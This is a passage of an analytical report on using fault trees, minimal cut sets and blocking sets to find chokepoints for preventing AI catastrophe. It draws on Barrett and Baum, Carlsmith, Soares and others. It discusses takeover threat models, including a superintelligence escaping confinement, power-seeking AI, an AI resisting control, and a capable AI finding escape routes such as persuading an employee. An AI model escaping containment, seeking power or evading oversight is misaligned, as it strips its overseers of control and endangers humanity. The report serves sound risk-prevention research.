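| All four must work | Both kinds must work | 97% |

Each measure's reliability is the same in every row, so estimating it more precisely would not resolve the uncertainty about how the measures combine. Barrett and Baum propose working through every combination of gates, perhaps assigning a probability to each. In a chokepoint search, a condition that is necessary in only some versions of the tree should be labeled that way.

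An intervention can also affect more than one condition. Baum and colleagues point out that strong confinement makes an escape less likely but could keep the AI from learning human values by reducing its contact with people. Bostrom has favoured isolating a superintelligence project almost completely, while Goertzel argues that contact with many human minds makes an AI safer. Suppose confinement cuts the probability that containment fails from 0.6 to 0.4 but raises the probability of unsafe goals from 0.5 to 0.8. The product of the two then rises from 0.30 to 0.32. Perfect confinement would make the product zero whatever the AI's goals were, but if confinement is imperfect, someone has to check the side effects. Baum and colleagues suggest getting around the trade-off by putting a large body of human decisions and ethical reflection inside the confinement for the AI to study.

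### Four survival stories

Fault trees start from disaster. Cappelen and colleagues start from survival, and ask how an argument for disaster could fail. The argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise can fail in two ways, which gives four survival stories:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
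- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some powerful systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They picture the stories as slices of Swiss cheese, each a layer of protection with holes in it. If a single layer works, humanity survives, so destruction requires all four to fail:

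destruction = no technical plateau AND no ban AND no alignment AND no oversight

Each of the four could therefore prevent a catastrophe. A technical plateau would require very little effort from anyone, but nobody can choose to cause one. The other three depend at least partly on human decisions, and each has its own difficulties.

A ban would require decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and coordinate even though each country or company would gain by continuing while others stopped. Cappelen and colleagues think that AI accidents might lead to a ban, as nuclear accidents held back reactor construction. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year and has not led to a general ban on its sources, and none of the precedents has restrained a technology for a thousand years.

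They define an AI system as aligned if it has no reason to destroy humanity, even if it doesn't share the best of human ethics. An AI that cared only about obscure mathematics might qualify, but it would still use scarce resources and might resist human control. Developers would also have little reason to stop at such an AI. If their most capable systems flew off into space and left everyone unharmed, the companies would go back to building systems they could use.

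Oversight has a similar problem. As long as AI systems remain safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful and possibly more dangerous. The tools for detecting bad intentions would always have to keep pace, and they rely on components that can fail.

A small annual risk becomes large over thousands of years. If a ban had a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. New systems would also keep arriving, and the protections would have to hold for every one, because destruction requires all the conditions in the formula to be met for a particular system (an AND) but only one of all the systems ever built has to meet them (an OR).

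Competition among developers looks like a common cause of failure in three of the four stories. By Cappelen and colleagues' own account, it makes a ban hard to agree on, creates pressure to replace harmless but useless systems, and pushes researchers beyond what their oversight can handle. This gives some reason to doubt their description of the challenges to the four stories as structurally independent. If competition is a common cause, the chance that all four stories fail is higher than multiplying their separate probabilities of failure would suggest, and reducing competition would strengthen three of them.

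### Is ruin a conjunction or a disjunction?

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the case for an AI takeover into six premises, all of which must hold for the disaster to occur: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that seek it but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in harmful ways; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has permanently lost its power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

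Nate Soares argued the opposite in *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* (2022). For Soares it is the good outcome that needs many things to go right. The state of the world has to allow someone to use AI for good, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisations in charge have to act well. Ruin follows if any of these fails. With letters for the requirements, the two positions are:

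- Carlsmith: ruin = A AND B AND C AND ...
- Soares: survival = X AND Y AND Z AND ..., so ruin = (not X) OR (not Y) OR (not Z) OR ...

A planner would much prefer Carlsmith's version to be right, because falsifying any one premise in a conjunction prevents the outcome. Six premises therefore mean six possible chokepoints. In a disjunction, the planner has to deal with every item. A planner who had solved alignment, for example, would still have to worry about a reckless company.

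Part of the disagreement comes from wording. "Humans fail to make the AI's goals safe" is one of six premises joined by AND near the top of Barrett and Baum's tree. Lower down, they divide it into three approaches to goal safety, five ways for each approach to fail, and two periods in which each failure could occur, which makes 30 boxes. Someone can therefore use the same tree to present the catastrophe as a chain of requirements, by quoting only the top, or as a long list of things that might go wrong, by quoting only the bottom.

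The wording can also affect the probabilities. Six premises with a probability of 0.8 each give a product of about 26 per cent. Splitting each premise in two and still assigning 0.8 to each half lowers the product to 7 per cent, although the risk is the same. The halves should have higher probabilities, because each covers less and the later ones assume that the earlier ones are true. Lists of dangers have the reverse problem. Five independent dangers with a probability of 0.2 each give a 67 per cent chance of ruin, and ten give 89 per cent, so an author can make ruin look more likely by dividing old dangers into new ones without reducing the probability of each.

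Fixing the wording still leaves open whether one success would be enough. If good oversight would save humanity even when alignment had failed, the catastrophe requires both failures, and an AND gate is correct. If a misaligned superintelligence would defeat any oversight, survival requires alignment, and a failure of alignment is sufficient for catastrophe. The answer depends on how powerful the AI would become and how quickly. The same question led Barrett and Baum to write "AND/OR?".

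The two positions can also both be right about different parts of one tree. Let S be "someone builds a superintelligence" and let R₁, R₂ and so on be the ways in which things could then go wrong:

ruin = S AND (R₁ OR R₂ OR R₃ OR ...)

Here any one of several dangers is enough to cause ruin once superintelligence exists, but every route requires S. The more convinced someone is that the bracket contains too many dangers to deal with, the more sense it makes to concentrate on S. *The problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches that conclusion and recommends not building superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that humanity could do so without destroying itself. One reader replied that they doubted this partly because they disagreed about the speed of takeoff. If people had several years to work with AI of roughly human ability before it became superintelligent, they might be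 able to deal with some of the dangers in the bracket.

"Don't build it" is a chokepoint only if somebody can enforce it. S has an OR gate beneath it because there are several ways and many places to build a superintelligence. The search therefore continues below S for whatever all of those ways require.

### Newer maps and missing routes

More recent models cover a wider range of catastrophes than the 2016 tree. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* maps six kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental harm and geopolitical conflict. In each map, a hazard leads to an event and then to consequences. For weapons, the hazard is an AI model that has the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Each stage offers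 a chance to intervene, but the interventions differ greatly between risks. Checking customers' identities, for example, is meant to prevent deliberate misuse and has no obvious bearing on unintended failures.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives assessors a procedure for finding routes to harm rather than a list of them. Assessors work through a classification of an AI system's features: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace routes forwards from these features to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little history for exact figures. They also record the assumptions behind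 each judgement.

Working both backwards and forwards helps test a claim that something is necessary for a catastrophe. A fault tree works backwards from the catastrophe, so an analyst who already suspects that computing power is essential may ask only how a catastrophe could happen with a lot of it. Working forwards from a small model's abilities to the harm they could do might reveal a route that needs very little computing power.

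Even so, the list may be incomplete, and Wisakanto and colleagues explain why AI is especially hard to map. Engineers can assess a power grid by combining the separate failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but a modern AI system doesn't divide neatly into such parts. Fine-tuning or a new release can change its behaviour after the assessment, and a capable system may find ways to fail, or to achieve its goals, that its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

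This difficulty affects some candidates more than others. Suppose every known way for an AI to escape involves persuading an employee. The AI can look for a way that doesn't, and a sufficiently capable AI may find one. Conditions that an AI needs to exist or become capable are safer candidates, because the AI cannot plan around them before they are met. However, its developers can find ways around them, and they are looking for cheaper and easier methods. For any candidate, an analyst can justifiably claim only that every route on the map needs it, and the claim should come with an account of how hard people have looked for routes that don't.

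### Risks that build up gradually

Some researchers think that searching for steps to block rests on a mistaken view of how the catastrophe might happen. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks, in which an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover causes the catastrophe, from accumulative ones. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms, such as misinformation, loss of privacy, biased automated decisions and economic instability, weaken society over a long period until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total does serious damage.

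Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different kind of slow decline in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, and people have less power to make institutions respond. The changes reinforce one another, because people who lose economic importance also lose political influence, which makes it harder for them to resist further replacement. This process could leave humans permanently powerless even if no AI rebels.

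The safety engineer Nancy Leveson raises a more general objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), arguing that models built from chains of failures miss many accidents in complex systems. Every component may work as designed while the interactions between components lead to disaster. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, in which the analyst asks which limits on the system's behaviour must be maintained and why the people and machines responsible failed to maintain them. *Dimensional Characterization* recommends Leveson's method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, for risks driven by feedback, and keeps traditional techniques for those with a simple chain of causes.

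Fault trees do have the weakness these objections describe. A standard tree cannot contain a loop in which A strengthens B and B strengthens A, and it does not easily show that the order and speed of events matter. There might also be no particular disruption that was necessary for an accumulative collapse, because a different set would have done the same damage.

A necessary condition can be a state that takes decades to develop, rather than a sudden event. Kasirzadeh's own definition of collapse requires that society has lost its resilience, a shock occurs, and recovery is impossible. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions must have stopped depending on people, and people must have no other way of controlling them. An analyst can put such states into a fault tree and use a different kind of model to study how they develop.

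Feedback can make prevention easier. A single loop needs all of its links to keep going, so each link is a candidate chokepoint. In one possible loop, companies replace workers with AI, the workers lose political influence, governments then remove protections for human workers, and companies replace still more of them. If people kept their political influence whether or not they had jobs, the loop would break at that point, even if automation continued.

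The reply is less convincing when there are several loops. People might lose political influence because they have lost their jobs, because governments no longer need their taxes, or because AI systems shape what they believe. If any one of these were enough on its own, breaking one loop would not help much. The climate comparison also suggests a problem of measurement. No single power station is necessary for global warming, but a high total of greenhouse gases is, so the effective target is the total. Governments can measure and cap carbon dioxide emissions, but there is no agreed measure of a society's resilience or its dependence on AI, and by the time the loss is obvious, it may be too late to reverse.

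For that reason, "society has lost its resilience" is not a chokepoint, and neither is "humans lose control". Leveson's question helps make the first specific enough to use. For example, a regulator could require a hospital to keep enough trained staff to run without its AI systems for a month, and check whether it did. If every route to irreversible dependence involved breaking such a limit, maintaining the limit would block them all. The analyst would have to show this for power grids, banks and armies as well as hospitals, and would probably end up with a set of limits instead of one.

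## Finding the minimal cut sets and blocking sets

A minute's thought is enough to find the chokepoints of an overflowing bath, but an analyst needs a procedure for a tree with fifty basic events. The procedure should list the minimal cut sets and the minimal blocking sets.

The following invented example has five basic events. The top event T is that some group causes a catastrophe with a highly capable AI system.

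- **C:** the group has access to many frontier chips, the most advanced processors for AI.
- **E:** the group has methods efficient enough to need only a few chips.
- **W:** the group obtains a model that others built, for example by stealing it.
- **S:** the safeguards fail.
- **D:** nobody detects the harm and stops it in time.

The group needs one of the first three to get its AI system, and S and D must also hold:

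T = (C OR E OR W) AND S AND D

C refers only to the chips of the group that causes the catastrophe, although whoever built the model in W probably used a lot of chips too. The causal field includes data, electricity and skilled staff. It also includes the few chips that E requires, on the assumption that nobody could keep a handful of chips from a determined group.

### Exact definitions

A set of basic events is a cut set if T occurs whenever all of them occur. A cut set is minimal if removing any event from it means it is no longer a cut set.

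A set of basic events is a blocking set if preventing every event in it prevents T, even when all other basic events occur. It is minimal if removing any event leaves a set that no longer blocks T.

Both definitions are for trees without NOT gates, where if some events bring about T, further events never undo it. The five basic events can occur or fail to occur in 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and seven of these produce T. The analyst only has to list three of the seven: {C, S, D}, {E, S, D} and {W, S, D}. The other four just add a second or third way for the group to get its AI system.

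A blocking set is minimal if dropping any one of its events would reopen a route, even if another blocking set has fewer events. In the example, {S} and {C, E, W} are both minimal blocking sets.

Minimal cut sets describe what could happen, which may differ from what caused a particular accident. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) connects the two by proving that, under two of the definitions of "actual cause" it compares, every member of every minimal cut set that occurred counts as a cause. If C, E, S and D all occurred, an investigator could therefore correctly name C as a cause, even though E would have been enough without it.

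### The opposite meaning in biology

Biologists who study metabolism use "minimal cut set" for what this report calls a minimal blocking set. They mean a minimal set of chemical reactions whose removal stops a cell from doing something, such as making an unwanted by-product. *Minimal cut sets in metabolic networks* (Klamt, Zanghellini and von Kamp, 2025) compares this with the engineers' usage. The definitions match if removing a reaction is the basic event and losing the cell's function is the system failure. But for someone trying to prevent a catastrophe, the catastrophe corresponds to the cell's unwanted function, and the biologists' cut set is what prevents it.

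One of the biologists' examples is a small network with two pathways to the same product. It has eight cut sets in their sense. Two contain a single reaction whose removal stops production, and the other six contain a pair of reactions. An engineer who took "production occurs" as the top event would call the first two single-event blocking sets.

Graph theorists also use "cut" in the blocking sense, for a set of links whose removal leaves no path between two points. Readers who move between these fields should check whether a "cut" completes a route or blocks it.

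### From the tree to the cut sets

The best-known procedure for finding cut sets is MOCUS, short for "method of obtaining cut sets". Fussell and Vesely proposed it in 1972, according to PTC's *Qualitative Analysis*, a guide to fault tree software. It works from the top of the tree downwards:

1. Write the top event in a row by itself.
2. Replace each AND gate with its inputs, all in the same row. The row gets longer.
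3. Replace each OR gate with its inputs, one per row, and copy the rest of the row each time. The number of rows grows.
4. Continue until only basic events remain. Each row is now a cut set.
5. Strike out any repeated event within a row, then delete any row that contains the whole of another row.

For the five-event example, the top gate is an AND, so its three inputs go into one row:

(C OR E OR W), S, D

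The OR gate then splits this row into three:

- C, S, D
- E, S, D
- W, S, D

No row contains another, so these are the minimal cut sets.

The last step matters when an event appears in more than one place in the tree. Ruijters and Stoelinga (2015), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, use the example of a computer with two processing units, either of which can do the work. Leaving out its memory and some other parts, each unit fails if its own processor fails or if the power supply fails, and the units share one power supply. MOCUS gives four rows:

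- processor 1, processor 2
- processor 1, power supply
- power supply, processor 2
- power supply, power supply

The last row shortens to "power supply". The two middle rows also contain the power supply, so the analyst deletes them. This leaves one failure that stops the computer by itself and one pair of failures that stop it together. If the analyst had given the power supply a different name under each unit, all four rows would have remained pairs, and it would have looked as if no single failure could stop the computer.

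The same mistake could occur with S and D. Suppose a company uses one AI model both to refuse dangerous requests and to watch for misuse. If that model fails (event M), both S and D happen. If the only other way for S to happen is s, and the only other way for D to happen is d, then "S AND D" has the minimal cut sets {M} and {s, d}. M alone is therefore enough to make both layers of protection fail, even though they looked separate.

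### From the cut sets to the blocking sets

A route needs all of its events, so preventing any one of them closes it. A blocking set must therefore contain at least one event from every minimal cut set. Mathematicians call a set with this property a hitting set. Computer security uses the same idea, with the attacker's routes in place of the cut sets. *Trust a Few* (2026), a paper on the assumptions protocols depend on, traces the mathematics to Reiter's theory of diagnosing faulty systems.

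Suppose a set H contains an event from every minimal cut set, and none of the events in H occurs. If T occurred, the events that did occur would include a whole minimal cut set. But that cut set contains an event from H, which did not occur. This is a contradiction, so H blocks T.

Now suppose H shares no events with some minimal cut set K. Then all the events in K can occur without any event in H occurring, and T follows, so H doesn't block T.

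If H contains just one condition, that condition blocks the top event exactly when it belongs to every minimal cut set. The proof assumes that the basic events can occur in any combination. If two events in a cut set can't occur together, that set isn't a possible route to the top event, and the analyst should delete it before looking for blocking sets.

One way to compute the minimal hitting sets is the Berge algorithm, which takes the cut sets one at a time. For the five-event example:

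1. Begin with {C, S, D}. Any one of its events hits it, so the candidates are {C}, {S} and {D}.
2. Take {E, S, D}. The candidates {S} and {D} already hit it, but {C} misses. Extend {C} with each event of the new set in turn, which gives {C, E}, {C, S} and {C, D}. Delete the last two, because they contain {S} and {D}.
3. Take {W, S, D}. Again {S} and {D} hit it, but {C, E} misses. Extending {C, E} in the same way leaves only {C, E, W} after the deletions.

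The minimal blocking sets are {S}, {D} and {C, E, W}. Klamt and colleagues report that this algorithm was about a hundred times faster than the one biologists first used, which built up combinations of reactions without using the known routes in this way.

The number and size of the minimal blocking sets depend heavily on how much the cut sets overlap. In *BFL* (2022), which introduces a formal language for querying fault trees, one small tree has two minimal cut sets of two events each, with no events in common. Picking one event from each gives 2 × 2 = 4 minimal blocking sets, each containing two events. In the five-event example, all three cut sets share S and D, so there are only three minimal blocking sets, two of which contain a single event.

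An analyst can also get the blocking sets directly from the tree, by changing every AND gate to an OR and every OR gate to an AND, and replacing each event with its prevention. MOCUS then lists the minimal blocking sets of the original tree. For the example, the changed tree is:

no T = (no C AND no E AND no W) OR no S OR no D

Each part between the ORs is one blocking set.

Some gates trigger when any k of their n inputs fail. To block such a gate, the planner has to prevent n − k + 1 of those failures. For example, if misuse goes unnoticed when at least two of three monitoring centres fail, a blocking set must keep two centres running, because if only one is protected, the other two can still fail. Lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology give the correct formula, but Ruijters and Stoelinga print n − k, which would wrongly give one centre here.

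Conversely, the minimal cut sets are the minimal hitting sets of the blocking sets. To hit {S}, {D} and {C, E, W}, a minimal set must include S, D and one of C, E or W, which gives back the original cut sets. Recovering them is a useful check on a calculation done by hand.

### How C becomes a chokepoint

In the full example, access to many chips is not a chokepoint because it belongs to only one of the three minimal cut sets. A group without many chips could still use efficient methods or somebody else's model. Removing those alternatives from the map would make access to many chips a chokepoint.

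| Ways to get the AI system | Minimal cut sets | Minimal blocking sets |
|---|---|---|
| C, E or W | {C, S, D}, {E, S, D}, {W, S, D} | {S}, {D}, {C, E, W} |
| C or E | {C, S, D}, {E, S, D} | {S}, {D}, {C, E} |
| C only | {C, S, D} | {S}, {D}, {C} |

With E and W gone, C belongs to every minimal cut set, and it is a chokepoint if someone can in practice control it.

An analyst may have good reason to delete E and W if no known method works with a few chips and the developers guard their models so well that nobody can take one. But the analyst may also have omitted these routes because they never thought of them. The calculation gives the same result in both cases, so it can't replace evidence about whether the routes exist.

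The other two blocking sets also deserve some suspicion, since a condition can look like a single target only because nobody has broken it down. S and D each block T alone in every row because both are inputs to the AND gate at the top of the formula. But "safeguards fail" may cover many separate failures. In the version where one AI model does both jobs, {S} becomes {M, s} and {D} becomes {M, d}. If s stands for ten different ways around the safeguards, the planner has to stop all ten as well as M.

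### Seven ways to create a seed AI

Barrett and Baum's tree for a superintelligence catastrophe is a harder test. Under "seed AI is created", their description gives nine basic events. Six of them are complete routes, and the other three are the steps of whole brain emulation. Since OR gates connect the routes, and an AND gate connects the three steps, MOCUS produces seven minimal cut sets:

1. {an AI that emerges from a network of AIs}
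2. {any other artificial general intelligence}
3. {a specialist in AI research}
4. {a partial copy of the human brain}
5. {any other new design}
6. {any other kind of seed AI}
7. {scanning a brain, translating the scan, running the simulation}

A blocking set must include at least one event from each of the seven minimal cut sets. The first six contain one event each, and the last contains the three steps of brain emulation, so there are three minimal blocking sets. Each has seven members, the six single events plus one of those steps, so preventing any one event would not block every pathway.

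All three blocking sets include the three "other" boxes, which no specific measure can stop. So no list of specific measures can make up a complete blocking set on this map.

A broader measure might do better if the routes share an input. Suppose an analyst could establish that every kind of seed AI needs a large amount of computation, Q. Adding Q to all seven cut sets would make {Q} a blocking set with one member. Barrett and Baum stop at the types of AI and don't list the inputs each type needs, so a shared input can't appear in their cut sets. An analyst looking for chokepoints should break such boxes down further. The "other" boxes would still be a problem, because the analyst would need a reason to think that an unknown design also needs Q.

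### Many cut sets, few blocking sets

The seed AI branch is one part of a much larger tree. Counting the sets for the whole tree requires two assumptions, because its gates are partly uncertain. Suppose that containment fails only if both the limits on takeoff and the containment of the superintelligence fail, and that any one of the three approaches to making the AI's goals safe would be enough. The counts are then:

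| Part of the tree | Basic events | Minimal cut sets | Minimal blocking sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seed AI is created | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Containment fails | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Humans fail to make the AI's goals safe | 30 | 1,000 | 3 |
| The three remaining conditions | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Whole tree | 50 | 84,000 | 11 |

The catastrophe requires all the parts, so each cut set of one part can combine with each cut set of the others, giving 7 × 12 × 1,000 × 1 = 84,000 cut sets. A planner only has to block one part, so there are 3 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 11 blocking sets.

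There are 84,000 cut sets, too many to read through, but only eleven blocking sets. Three of these are single conditions that people can do little about, such as whether a takeoff is possible. The smallest of the others requires that developers try to contain the superintelligence and that it fail to escape. The largest have ten conditions. A shorter blocking set isn't necessarily easier to achieve, since keeping a superintelligence from escaping may be harder than meeting all ten conditions in a larger set.

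Swapping the gates and computing the blocking sets directly makes sense for a tree like this. Computing the cut sets is better when a tree consists mainly of separate routes under an OR gate. For example, ten routes with three events each and no events in common have ten minimal cut sets but 3¹⁰ = 59,049 minimal blocking sets.

The figure of 84,000 also depends on treating the fifty boxes as unrelated. Barrett and Baum point out that people can train an AI's goals during takeoff only if the takeoff is slow. A fast takeoff would defeat the training approach as well as the limits on takeoff, so the three boxes for fast takeoff belong in both parts of the tree. Adding them and deleting the rows that become redundant leaves 46,200 minimal cut sets. There are still eleven blocking sets, but the one for the training approach grows from ten events to thirteen, because people can rely on training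 only if they also prevent all three kinds of fast takeoff.

### When the lists get too long

Engineering trees can be far larger, and Stamatelatos and colleagues report that some have more than a million minimal cut sets. To handle so many, software often skips any set whose estimated probability falls below a cutoff, such as one in a trillion. This hardly affects an estimate of the total risk, but it can produce a false chokepoint, because a condition that appears in every set the program kept may be missing from one it skipped. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that analysts often look only for cut sets with few members, which can produce false chokepoints in the same way.

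An analyst can test whether a single condition is necessary without listing every minimal cut set. The analyst assumes that the condition doesn't occur and that every other basic event does, then works out whether the top event follows. If it doesn't, preventing that condition is enough to block the top event. Fifty such tests will find every necessary condition in a tree with fifty basic events.

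Testing combinations of events takes longer than testing events one at a time. Fifty events form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Klamt and colleagues calculate that a metabolic network with 2,000 reactions has about 265 trillion combinations of five. A computer that tested a thousand a second would need more than 8,400 years to test them all.

If no event appears twice in the tree, the analyst can quickly find the size of the smallest blocking set. Each basic event counts as 1. At an OR gate, the analyst adds the inputs' counts, because the planner has to block every input. At an AND gate, the analyst takes the smallest count, because blocking one input is enough. For the seed AI branch this gives seven, from six single events and one step of brain emulation.

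Repeated events break this rule. Take two routes that both need chips:

T = (chips AND data) OR (chips AND stolen code)

The rule gives 1 + 1 = 2, but withholding chips blocks both routes at once. The rule is least reliable when routes share a condition like this, and a chokepoint search is meant to find such conditions.

*A Near-Term Quantum Computing Approach for Hard Computational Problems in Space Exploration* (2012) describes finding the smallest cut set as easy in a pure tree but NP-complete when events repeat. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard in general, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly.

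Despite this obstacle, many large cases are manageable in practice. *Enumeration of Smallest Intervention Strategies in Genome-Scale Metabolic Networks* (von Kamp and Klamt, 2014) showed this for the bacterium *E. coli*. Its method looks for the smallest blocking sets directly, without first listing the routes, and it found every minimal combination of up to five reactions whose removal stops the bacterium from growing. The published AI risk trees are tiny by comparison, so wrong gates and missing routes are a much greater concern for analysts than computing time.

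### Trees with NOT gates

A NOT gate lets the absence of an event contribute to the outcome, so preventing something can make matters worse. Ruijters and Stoelinga mention that in engineering this often indicates a mistake in the model. In a model of people it may be accurate. The crime of Smith and Jones is an example, with A for their actions, X for whatever else they needed and Z for their boss's readiness to send replacements:

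crime = (A AND X) OR (NOT A AND Z)

MOCUS gives the rows {A, X} and {not A, Z}. This list is incomplete because it omits {X, Z}, which is sufficient whether or not A occurs.

If the planner can only prevent events, the blocking sets are simple to find. The analyst expands the tree into rows and discards any row that requires the same event both to occur and not to occur. The analyst then deletes the NOT conditions from the remaining rows, pessimistically assuming that they will hold whenever they would help to cause the outcome. This leaves the rows {A, X} and {Z}, so the minimal blocking sets are {A, Z} and {X, Z}. The second set lets the police deprive Smith and Jones of something they need instead of stopping them.

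## Ranking the candidates by probability

The five-event example has three minimal blocking sets: {S}, {D} and {C, E, W}. Suppose a government can fund either better safeguards to prevent S or better detection to prevent D, but not both. Preventing either event would rule out the catastrophe, so the tree's structure gives no reason to prefer one. C, E and W also occupy identical positions in the tree, but a planner would want to know if half of all groups could buy enough chips (C) and hardly any could steal a model (W).

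The blocking sets also describe only complete prevention, while most real measures just make an event less likely. Making a chokepoint event less likely may reduce the risk less than completely preventing some other event, and comparing the two requires probabilities.

Suppose that, for some group over ten years, C has a probability of 0.5, E 0.2, W 0.3, S 0.4 and D 0.5. These numbers are invented, and for now the events are independent. The group gets its AI system unless all three routes fail:

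P(C or E or W) = 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.72

The catastrophe T also requires S and D:

P(T) = 0.72 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.144

### Three measures of importance

Engineers rank basic events with importance measures. In *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis* (1975), Lambert compares such a ranking to a sensitivity analysis and uses it to find a system's weaknesses and choose what to upgrade.

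Birnbaum importance is the difference an event makes to the probability of the top event:

B(i) = P(T if i occurs) − P(T if someone prevents i)

If the group has many chips, the catastrophe requires only S and D, which have a joint probability of 0.2. If it doesn't, the catastrophe also requires E or W. At least one of these is available with probability 0.44, so the risk is 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.088. The Birnbaum importance of C is the difference between the two risks, 0.2 − 0.088 = 0.112, so lowering the probability of C by 0.1 lowers the overall risk by 0.0112.

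Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk in which at least one complete cut set contains the event:

FV(i) = P(at least one minimal cut set containing i occurs) / P(T)

Only {C, S, D} contains C. That set has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is 69 per cent of 0.144.

The third measure is the amount of risk that disappears if someone prevents the event altogether:

R(i) = P(T) − P(T if someone prevents i) = P(i) × B(i)

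For C this is 0.144 − 0.088 = 0.056, or 39 per cent of the total.

| Event | Probability | Birnbaum importance | Fussell-Vesely importance | Share of risk removed by preventing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: many chips | 0.5 | 0.112 | 69% | 39% |
| E: efficient methods | 0.2 | 0.070 | 28% | 10% |
| W: someone else's model | 0.3 | 0.080 | 42% | 17% |
| S: safeguards fail | 0.4 | 0.360 | 100% | 100% |
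| D: nobody stops the harm in time | 0.5 | 0.288 | 100% | 100% |

S and D both score 100 per cent in the last two columns, as does any condition that belongs to every minimal cut set, but they differ in Birnbaum importance. An event's own probability doesn't affect its Birnbaum importance, so S scores higher than D only because the event it has to combine with is more likely. Lowering the probability of S by 0.1 reduces the risk by 0.036, compared with 0.029 for D. But halving either probability would halve the risk, so the better choice depends on how much each probability could be lowered for the same money.

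A planner can also use these probabilities to compare a chokepoint with an event that isn't one. Preventing C leaves a risk of 0.088. To match that by improving safeguards, the planner would have to lower the probability of S from 0.4 to about 0.24. If the best available safeguards only lower it to 0.3, cutting off chips reduces the risk more, even though two other routes stay open.

### Why preventing C removes only 39 per cent

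C takes part in 69 per cent of the risk, but preventing it removes only 39 per cent because the group may have a second way to get its AI system. When C, S and D all occur, there is a 0.44 chance that E or W has occurred too. The probability of 0.1 for that cut set therefore divides into two parts:

- 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044, where the catastrophe would happen without the chips
- 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.056, where it would not

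The first part is like the case of the prisoner shot by two soldiers at once. An investigator might reasonably want the Fussell-Vesely figure, which measures how often chips would be involved, but a planner needs the risk reduction. In this example, large numbers of chips are involved in 69 per cent of the risk, but citing that figure overstates the case for controlling chips.

When two events can substitute for each other, preventing both removes more risk than the sum of their separate effects. Preventing C alone removes 39 per cent of the risk and preventing W alone removes 17 per cent, which adds up to 56. Preventing both removes 72 per cent, because preventing W removes about twice as much risk once C is gone. In Rothman's table of component causes, blocking two parts of the same pie achieved less than the sum of their shares. Here the two events belong to different cut sets, so either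 can still lead to the outcome when the other is prevented.

A planner who funds only measures that remove at least a fifth of the risk would therefore fund chip controls and reject measures against E and W, even though all three together would remove the whole risk. The planner has to recalculate the ranking after each choice, and even then it is valid only if nobody reacts to being blocked.

### Common causes

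The calculation so far treats S and D as independent. They wouldn't be if one AI model provided both the safeguards and the monitoring, so that its failure, M, made both S and D certain. Let M have a probability of 0.2. To keep their overall probabilities at 0.4 and 0.5, the chance that each happens without M must be 0.25 for S and 0.375 for D. Then:

P(S and D) = 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.375) = 0.275

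P(T) = 0.72 × 0.275 = 0.198

The risk is more than a third higher than 0.144, although no individual probability in the original list has changed. An analyst who measured S and D separately with perfect accuracy would still get the wrong answer by multiplying them.

The priorities also change. Preventing M would reduce the risk by 66 per cent, to 0.0675, whereas fixing every other weakness in the safeguards would reduce it by 27 per cent, to 0.144. S is still a chokepoint, but a programme that works on safeguards without addressing the shared model would miss most of the benefit.

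The separate probabilities are compatible with any risk from zero to 0.288. The risk would be zero if S and D never occurred together, and 0.288 if D occurred whenever S did.

A common cause can also lower the total risk. Suppose S and D are independent again, but backing from a rich state, which has a probability of 0.2, gives a group chips, efficient methods and a stolen model. If C, E and W keep their overall probabilities, the risk falls from 0.144 to 0.1125, because the three routes now tend to be open to the same groups and fewer groups have at least one route.

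In this version, taking chips away from every group would lower the risk only to 0.06. Groups without many chips would pose a risk of just 0.025, so an analyst who relied on that figure would overestimate the benefit of removing chips. The risks differ because groups that ordinarily lack chips also lack a rich backer, whereas a state-backed group that has lost its chips still has its other two routes. The formulas above therefore refer to someone preventing an event, which can differ from merely observing that it didn't happen.

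### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate such probabilities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose six steps for estimating them:

1. Choose scenarios. For cyberattacks, combining types of attacker, target and technique gives 560 possibilities, from which the modellers keep a small, plausible set.
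2. Build a model of each scenario.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, from historical data, case studies and expert review.
4. Choose measurable indicators of AI ability, at present mainly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how AI at each level of ability would change the numbers in the model.
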